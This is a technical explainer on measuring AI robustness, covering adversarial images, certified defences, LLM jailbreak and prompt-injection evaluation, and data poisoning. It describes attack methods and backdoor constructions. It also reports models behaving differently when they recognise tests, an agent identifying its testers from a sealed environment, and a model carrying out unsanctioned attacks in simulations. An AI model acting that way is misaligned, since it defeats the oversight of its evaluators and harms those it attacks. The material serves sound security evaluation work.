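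AutoAttack catches much of this, but a fixed set of attacks cannot suit every defence. One entry on RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output changes abruptly as the image changes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and one more run of PGD reduced this to 7.40%, and a separate adaptive attack on another network with the same defence reduced that network's accuracy to 0.16%.

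The problem is not confined to old entries. MeanSparse, from 2024, is an add-on that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of a network that has already had adversarial training. RobustBench lists three networks both with and without it:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
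| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The MeanSparse add-on seems to help all three networks under AutoAttack. Under the adapted attack, which combines PGD with BPDA, each network does slightly worse with the add-on than without it. Bunzel ranks networks by their AutoAttack scores and so still names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

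The robust accuracy of another entry, a 2021 defence based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators computed adversarial images on the network it was built from and tested them on the defended version. This transfer attack needs no gradient from the defence. RobustBench's maintainers accept that adaptive attacks are valuable but describe them as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. They therefore use AutoAttack for every entry, invite outsiders to submit better attacks, and report the lowest known robust accuracy.

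### AI agents as testers

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, and AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can do some of the work. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of image defences from research code and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it has to alter within a set limit. The agent breaks the defence if the altered images cut accuracy to less than half its level without an attack.

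In the published version of the benchmark, several agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Results on the exercises also predicted little about results on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

In an earlier version of the study, the most successful agent on real code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. It carried out a working one-step attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. In some of the failed cases, the agent had a gradient that was not useful for the attack and never found the right fix. It could detect that the attack had failed but did not recognise gradient masking as the cause.

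These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. The attacks in the earlier version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so an evaluator can try an agent first at little expense. A successful attack shows that the tested implementation is weak, but a failed one is very little evidence that it is strong, since many attempts failed only because of old software libraries. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks.

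### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

As with tree ensembles, only a proof can rule out a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let *p* be a proven lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy receives the top label. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

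*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. The worst network for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the cloud's centre. The top label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, so the attacker has to move the image by at least 1.28σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a smaller move.

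Evaluators cannot compute the true probability for a large network, so they estimate it. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the top label, the true probability is at least about 0.90 with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, even if all copies agree, the evaluator can certify a radius of only about 1.2 with 1,000 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000. More noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it tends to lower *p* because it makes the images harder to recognise.

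The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the company would have to run its phishing detector on many noisy copies of every screenshot, which might be too slow for incoming mail.

A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64 also cannot replace a test at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, well outside the radius. The certificate does cover changing a single brightness value by up to 163 levels, whereas the ℓ∞ limit allows only 8.

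### Exact verification

An exact verifier checks the original network, and its result has no statistical uncertainty. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative (off) and otherwise pass the input on unchanged (on). Once the verifier has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and the verifier can determine whether any allowed change to the input leads to a wrong answer for that combination. This is difficult because there can be so many combinations. If 1,000 units could each be on or off under the allowed changes, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a 302-digit number.

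Verifiers can rule out many combinations of active and inactive units without checking them one by one, but in *Reluplex* (2017) Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as it is for tree ensembles. In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues called formal verification of neural networks "at least extremely difficult". A larger perturbation bound ε makes the check harder still, because more units could be either active or inactive. The computing time for randomised smoothing grows only with the time needed to run the network and the number of noisy copies of the input, so the method can handle networks far too large for an exact check.

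Another kind of proof takes less computation because it calculates a range of possible values for each layer instead of considering every combination. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify an image that is safe. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow. RobustBench lists a five-layer network of this kind with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a robust accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy within the limit is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the best entry.

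### The redesigned phishing page

Suppose the company's phishing detector keeps 90% robust accuracy on its screenshots at a limit of 8/255, even under a well-made adaptive attack. A phisher who adds faint noise to a fake bank page will then usually fail. But she has no reason to keep the page almost the same. She needs a page that customers will take for the bank's but that the detector will not recognise as the bank's. She can change the colours, redraw the logo, move the login box or leave the logo out.

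The test does not cover even a very simple redesign. If she changes a white background to a light grey 20 levels darker, every background pixel moves by more than twice the limit. The change is also far outside the certified radius of 0.64. A screenshot reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and darkening all of them by 20 levels changes the image by about 30 in ℓ2 norm, nearly fifty times the radius. The detector may well handle a grey background, but neither the robust accuracy nor the certificate is evidence that it will. A high score is also no evidence against a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the limit.

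A low score would have been more informative, because failure within the limit is evidence of a real weakness, whereas success leaves all larger changes untested. The phisher can set the pixels of her own page almost freely, for instance by displaying one large picture, so if tiny changes fool the detector, she can probably use them. She would still have to make sure they survive the browser's rendering and the detector's resizing.

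Averaging over test images can also make the phisher's task look harder than it is. RobustBench counts any wrong label as a failure, but the company mainly cares about fake pages that pass as harmless, so it should calculate robust accuracy separately for fake pages. The phisher can choose which page to send. If she had ten pages, each with an independent 10% chance of being vulnerable, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was vulnerable, and she could send that page to everyone. Real pages resemble each other, so the true chance may be lower.

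To test the detector against redesigned pages, the company could have people build fake pages with increasing effort, from changing the background colour to rebuilding the page completely, and record the share that the detector catches at each level. It would also have to check that the pages still convince customers, because otherwise they pose no threat. The real phishing pages that Ji and colleagues examined would be a good starting point, since criminals had already found designs that worked. Such a test gives no guarantee, and its result depends on how inventive the testers are.

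The detector's second check compares the page's address with the bank's, but only after the network has recognised the page as the bank's. The phisher cannot put her page at the bank's real address, so the check would detect a mismatch. If a redesign stops the network from recognising the page, however, the detector never runs the check.

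## Evaluating large language models

An attacker writing to a language model has at least as much freedom as a phisher redesigning a web page. The attacker can write one sentence or ten pages, in any language, and spread the request over several messages. Tests on images use ε to limit how much an attacker may change the input, but researchers have no agreed equivalent for text. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because changing one word can reverse it and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

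An LLM's output is harder to score than a spam filter's, which either matches the label or does not. An LLM asked for help with a weapon may refuse, give a vague lecture, invent a method that would fail, or supply one that works, and the tester has to decide which of these count as successful attacks. LLMs also receive instructions and data through the same channel, so the tester has to consider everything the model reads, including text that its user never sees.

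Gradients also help less with text than with images. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that GCG, a well-known gradient method for text, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a string of only 20 tokens. Testers therefore rely more on other LLMs or people to write attacks in ordinary language.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, as when an employee gets the company's mail assistant to draft a phishing email. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user through the model, for example by sending an email that makes the assistant forward the payroll file. The categories overlap, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection. They call an injection indirect when it reaches the model inside a document, web page or email.

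Jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection need different tests. A jailbreaker sees every refusal and can reword the request, whereas an outsider who emails hidden instructions to an assistant may get no feedback unless it replies. Scoring also differs, because someone has to read a jailbroken model's phishing email to judge whether it would work, but the mail server's log shows whether an assistant sent a payroll file outside the company.

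Results for direct chat attacks can be a poor guide to results for indirect injections, and vice versa. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents (LLMs that can use software tools) built on 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct chat attacks. Testing these agents only through chat would have missed the more successful type of attack.

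### The model and the application around it

The company's application includes the rented model, the assistant's standing instructions, its access to the mailbox, any filters and the rules about which actions need approval. The supplier can test the model without knowing about the other parts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends tests that match the setting where people will use the system.

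Suppose that in 5% of attempts, the model obeys an injected instruction to forward a file to a new address. If the software asks an employee to approve every such message, and employees wrongly approve one in ten, the attack succeeds against the application in 0.5% of attempts. An application can also be less secure than its model. If the search function fetches files that the user has no right to see, the assistant may reveal them in reply to an ordinary question, however well the model resists attack.

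Both rates are worth measuring. The model's rate shows how much the surrounding software has to catch. This rate will matter more if the company drops the approval step because employees find it tiresome.

### A test from start to finish

The tester first chooses which behaviours count as failures. For jailbreaks, many researchers use HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that range from building weapons to writing spam. For prompt injection, a common choice is AgentDojo, which simulates settings such as an office workspace and a travel service. Each AgentDojo test pairs a task from the user with a task from the attacker. A company would write its own list of failures, and the most serious ones may look minor. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which the attacker gets an email assistant to mark a message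 about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

Next, the tester needs attacks, which can come from a published list, another LLM or people who try to break the system themselves. AgentDojo comes with a fixed list, which makes tests easy to repeat, but developers of defences soon learned to beat it.

The evaluator runs each attack several times because an LLM's output is partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked, many failed against the same model. If an attack works one time in five, a single run misses it 80% of the time and ten runs miss it 11% of the time.

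A judge then decides which outputs count as successes. *Exploring Advanced Methodologies in Security Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic design in which a second LLM compares each prompt with the response. When an agent takes actions, a program can check the log of what it did.

Finally, the tester divides successes by attempts to get the attack success rate. A rate of 2% means little to a reader who does not know which behaviours were tested, what the attacker knew, how many tries were allowed, or who or what judged success. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result.

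### How the judge changes the result

Let α be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

*s*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose the true success rate (α) is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes (*s*) but also flags 5% of failures as successes (*f*). Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed and the judge recognises 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 failures. The tester therefore reports a success rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and 495 of the 585 reported successes are actually failures.

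If people check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate its true positive rate *s* and false positive rate *f*, an evaluator can estimate the true success rate as α = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). At low success rates, however, small errors in *f* change the result substantially. Estimating *f* at 4% instead of 5% gives a true rate of about 2.2%, while estimating it at 6% gives a negative rate. When successes are rare, it is safer to have a person read every output the judge flags and a sample of the rest.

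Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 10%, but the second pads its refusals with long explanations that cause more judge errors. If *f* is 2% for the first model and 12% for the second, the reported rates are 10.8% and 19.8%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) analyses this bias and notes that some test requests are not really harmful. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% for jailbreaks on "political activities", which the 2026 paper calls misleading because of the prompts used.

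Even a judge that makes no errors needs a definition of a successful attack. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, gives refusals a score of zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. A model may agree to a harmful request and then produce nothing useful, which a judge that checks only for refusals would count as a full success.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the attack success rate depended heavily on the definition of success. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios an LLM also scored from 0 to 10 how well the agent's final reply hid it. Dziemian and colleagues took the pass mark of 7 from earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and also passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases,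 which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For a company that wants to know how often its files would leak, hidden or not, the 16% is the relevant figure.

Attackers can also fool the LLM judge that scores their attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not show that the defence had failed. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a statistical framework for measuring how reliable LLM judges are.

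### Several success rates from one competition

The 2026 competition had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The organisers left four trial scenarios out of the final results. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% across all attempts and 12.8% across those they chose to submit.

The differences are larger for individual models. For the last row of the table, the organisers took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the models.

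| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios (of 37) broken at least once | 35.1% | 100% |
| Saved attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, although it looks almost safe in the second row. The success rate per attempt might matter most to a company with one assistant and one attacker in mind, but a supplier whose model runs in thousands of applications should care more about the number of scenarios in which attacks succeed.

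The results in the last row depend on where the saved attacks came from. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak models will therefore make it look more secure than it is. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the saved attacks, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gap may exist because the set included attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 Pro but none designed for Gemini 3 Pro.

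Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. However, more skilled or patient attackers might exceed those rates. Most models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The saved attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

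The number of queries matters as much as the choice of measure. The organisers of the 2025 competition built a benchmark from its best attacks and recorded how many behaviours each model showed after 1, 10 and 100 queries. Models showed 20% to 60% of the behaviours after one query, and most showed close to 100% after ten.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the company tries 300 injections on its mail assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is

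(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of seeing no successes, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians usually take 5% as the cut-off, so they would say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper limit after *n* attempts without a success is about 3/*n*. The rule works because 0.05 is about e⁻³ and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small, so *np* has to be about 3. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts without a success.

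An attack that rarely succeeds can still work if the attacker repeats it many times. The table gives the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt.

| True success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

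Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. If attempts are independent, a persistent spammer who sends that many could still be almost certain to break a system that resisted all 300 test attempts.

Test injections are seldom independent. If the company's 300 injections consist of ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has only ten independent results. The upper limit on the attack success rate then rises from 1% to about 26%. In the 2026 competition, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, but all 63 came from one person, so they are closer to one independent discovery than to 63.

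The competition's results for Claude Opus 4.5 also show how far off the simple formula can be. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Participants chose their own targets, which probably explains some of the difference, but successes also seem to have been concentrated in scenarios easier to attack.

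Dependence between attempts can help or hurt the defender. Suppose a 1% average success rate means that attacks always work on one mailbox in a hundred and never on the other 99. An attacker who sends 1,000 messages to a single mailbox then has a 1% chance of success, but she is certain to succeed if she writes to every mailbox. An attacker who learns from her failures does better than the formula predicts, because her later attempts are more likely to succeed than her first. In the competition, several models began to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good method and reused it.

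Testers can address some of these problems by counting independent ideas, scenarios and attackers as well as attempts. They should also publish the results for each scenario, since an average can hide one, such as a particular mailbox, where attacks always succeed.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A large sample does not make up for weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from several AI companies and universities, tested 12 published defences. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose method that took no account of the defence.

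The researchers used four kinds of attack, and for each defence they chose the ones they thought most likely to work. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an LLM proposed a text, saw the response and a score, and tried again up to five times. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each target, and training then made it more likely to produce texts like those that had scored well. In the search attack, an LLM rewrote promising texts from a growing pool while a second LLM rated the results. In the fourth attack, more than 500 people competed to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

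The table gives the highest success rate of an automated attack on each defence.

| Kind of defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Further training of the model | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
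| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

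On a subset of scenarios that both attacked, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people. Still, a company that tests only with automated tools could miss much of what determined people would find.

These rates do not show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, which a real outsider may not be able to see. They also counted a target as broken if any of many attempts worked. The study therefore shows that a well-resourced attacker can defeat these defences, but not how much effort each one adds to an attack.

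The human competition provides some mixed evidence on effort. With MELON in place, the share of submissions that beat one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard in place, the share that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Each comparison comes from a single pair of tasks, and participants chose where to spend their time, so neither is a good estimate of how well the defence would work elsewhere. The researchers still recommend filters as one useful layer, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

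### Hours of expert effort

If skilled attackers eventually break every system, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) therefore measures how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The experts had found one for every system they had tested.

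The effort needed to break a system's safeguards varied greatly. For requests about biological weapons, an expert broke one system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both would have failed a yes-or-no test of whether their safeguards could be broken, although the second took about 40 times as long.

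That progress was limited to certain systems and topics. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (staff who play the attacker), gave figures in *State of Jailbreaks* of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A supplier's result on weapons is therefore weak evidence of whether an employee could get the same model to write a convincing phishing email. More capable models are not reliably safer. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much work developers put into their defences.

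The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. In another test, the team used its own algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

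Such tools make expert hours hard to compare over time. If an automated attack does in one hour what used to take an expert seven, an unchanged model can lose most of its measured resistance. The figures also come from a small number of attempts by unusually skilled people. The institute expects novices to take much longer, and it warns that a model willing to answer may not give accurate, usable help.

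### Models that recognise a test

An LLM may behave differently in a test than in real use, because its input can contain signs that the situation is artificial, such as invented company names or a mailbox with only six emails. A spam filter, by contrast, gives a message the same score whether a tester or a spammer sent it. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no stated intention to underperform, but in a few cases models identified the situation as an evaluation and acted differently. The search used an automated monitor that read the models' outputs and written reasoning, so it could have missed cases where a model detected the test but wrote nothing about it.

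Agents with tools can find out far more than chatbots. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model can look safer than it is if it recognises tests. Suppose the mail assistant obeys 5% of injections in real use, but recognises 60% of tests and resists every attack in those. The tester will measure a 2% success rate for injections. Recognition also makes the results less informative. If 300 test attacks all fail, only 120 of them provide information about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.5% for the real success rate instead of 1%.

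Tests can also make a model look more harmful than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a game may be more willing to do harm. The 63 near-identical attacks in the 2026 competition worked by presenting the interaction as a simulation. The same uncertainty applies to tests without an attacker. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. How often it would do so outside a simulation depends partly on whether it believed the simulations were real.

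The company can reduce the problem by testing the assistant in a copy of a real mailbox, with the real tools connected to dummy accounts and the attacks hidden among ordinary messages. It can also run the same attacks in an obviously artificial mailbox. If the success rates differ, the assistant is responding to the setting, and the company should rely on the more realistic test. The assistant may still have recognised both mailboxes as tests if the rates are the same.

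## Poisoned data and backdoors from training

Unlike an LLM without a backdoor, a model with one can behave differently in a test without recognising that it is being tested, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never set the backdoor off.

Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data or feedback, but an attacker who controls the training itself can plant one without poisoning any data. Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything, and that damage shows up on any test set the attacker has not altered. The same test can miss a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

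### Attacks on a support vector machine and an image network

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked classifiers that told two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They trained each classifier on 100 images, then added one crafted image. To make it, they copied a 7, labelled it 1 and retrained the classifier. They then calculated which small changes to the pixels would most worsen the classifier's performance on 500 other images, made those changes, retrained and repeated. In the runs they show, the crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than mislabelling the image without changing its pixels.

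The attacker in this experiment knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. One poisoned message among 10,000 would also probably do much less damage than one poisoned image among 100. But attackers often have more than one chance to poison a model. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that they can target classifiers that owners retrain on data collected during use. Attackers could poison the company's spam filter this way if it learns from messages that employees report.

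In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in an image network that classifies digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner and gave the copies a label of their choice. They did this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false label. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the digits with the bright pixel. In a variant that made the network label each digit as the next one, the attack worked even when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data.

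They then attacked a network that recognised American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a sticky note on it.

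When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop hidden by the averages. A buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but only if they had a network without the backdoor for comparison.

Gu and colleagues also retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, using unpoisoned data, as a company might adapt a downloaded network to detect phishing pages. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one built from a clean network. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the one built from a clean network. The backdoor had therefore survived retraining in a weaker form.

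### Poisoning an LLM with 250 documents

Earlier LLM researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

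The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some with different amounts of clean data.

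One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the attacker contributed 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The share was 0.0035% for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant while the amount of clean text grew more than 20-fold.

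Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. It also held when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

An attacker could plausibly get that much text into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of a common training dataset. That is well over a thousand times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data.

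It is unclear how far the result extends to more harmful behaviour. The researchers chose gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance, because they could measure it without further training. They do not know whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a malicious action in a particular situation, needs more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Earlier studies disagree about this, and in the researchers' own experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The fine-tuning attack produced harmful behaviour, but it requires access to a smaller dataset that developers can guard more closely.

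| | Support vector machine | Image network | LLM (13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 1 crafted image | Copies of digits with a bright pixel | 250 documents |
| Share of training data | About 1% | 10% | 0.00016% |
| Effect | Error rises from 2–5% to 15–20% | Attacker's label on over 99% of triggered digits | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Does an ordinary accuracy test show it? | Yes | No | No |

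The shares do not rank the three types by difficulty, because the attackers had different goals and different knowledge.

### Why tests of the finished model miss a backdoor

Suppose one legitimate email in a million happens to contain the trigger. A test set of 10,000 emails then has about a 1% chance of including such an email, which would add just one error to the results. But the attacker can send an email with the trigger whenever she likes.

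Trying every possible trigger takes too long. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, which would take about 32 years to check at a million a second. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared, which is easy for gibberish but difficult for code with a subtle flaw.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

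*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's setting, a client hires a contractor to train a classifier with two possible answers. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets her reverse the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

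The proven result depends on the client's access. If the client can only query the classifier (black-box access), the contractor can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The contractor adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier. In a loan application, the signature could sit in the last digits of the requested amount. The client would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, and seeing other people's triggered applications would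 not help. However, the construction does not hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model.

If the client sees all the weights and the training data (white-box access), the theorem covers only particular kinds of network, with one hidden layer whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and then leaves alone. One kind computes

*h*(**x**) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(**g**ᵢ·**x** + *b*ᵢ)) )

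where the algorithm draws the **g**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and learns only the *w*ᵢ. The contractor runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the **g**ᵢ from a rigged source. Adding her key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

Telling the rigged numbers from random ones would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers rely on these problems for codes meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks of on-off units, based on a different assumption. In both constructions, the contractor adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the key. The signature method avoids this weakness.

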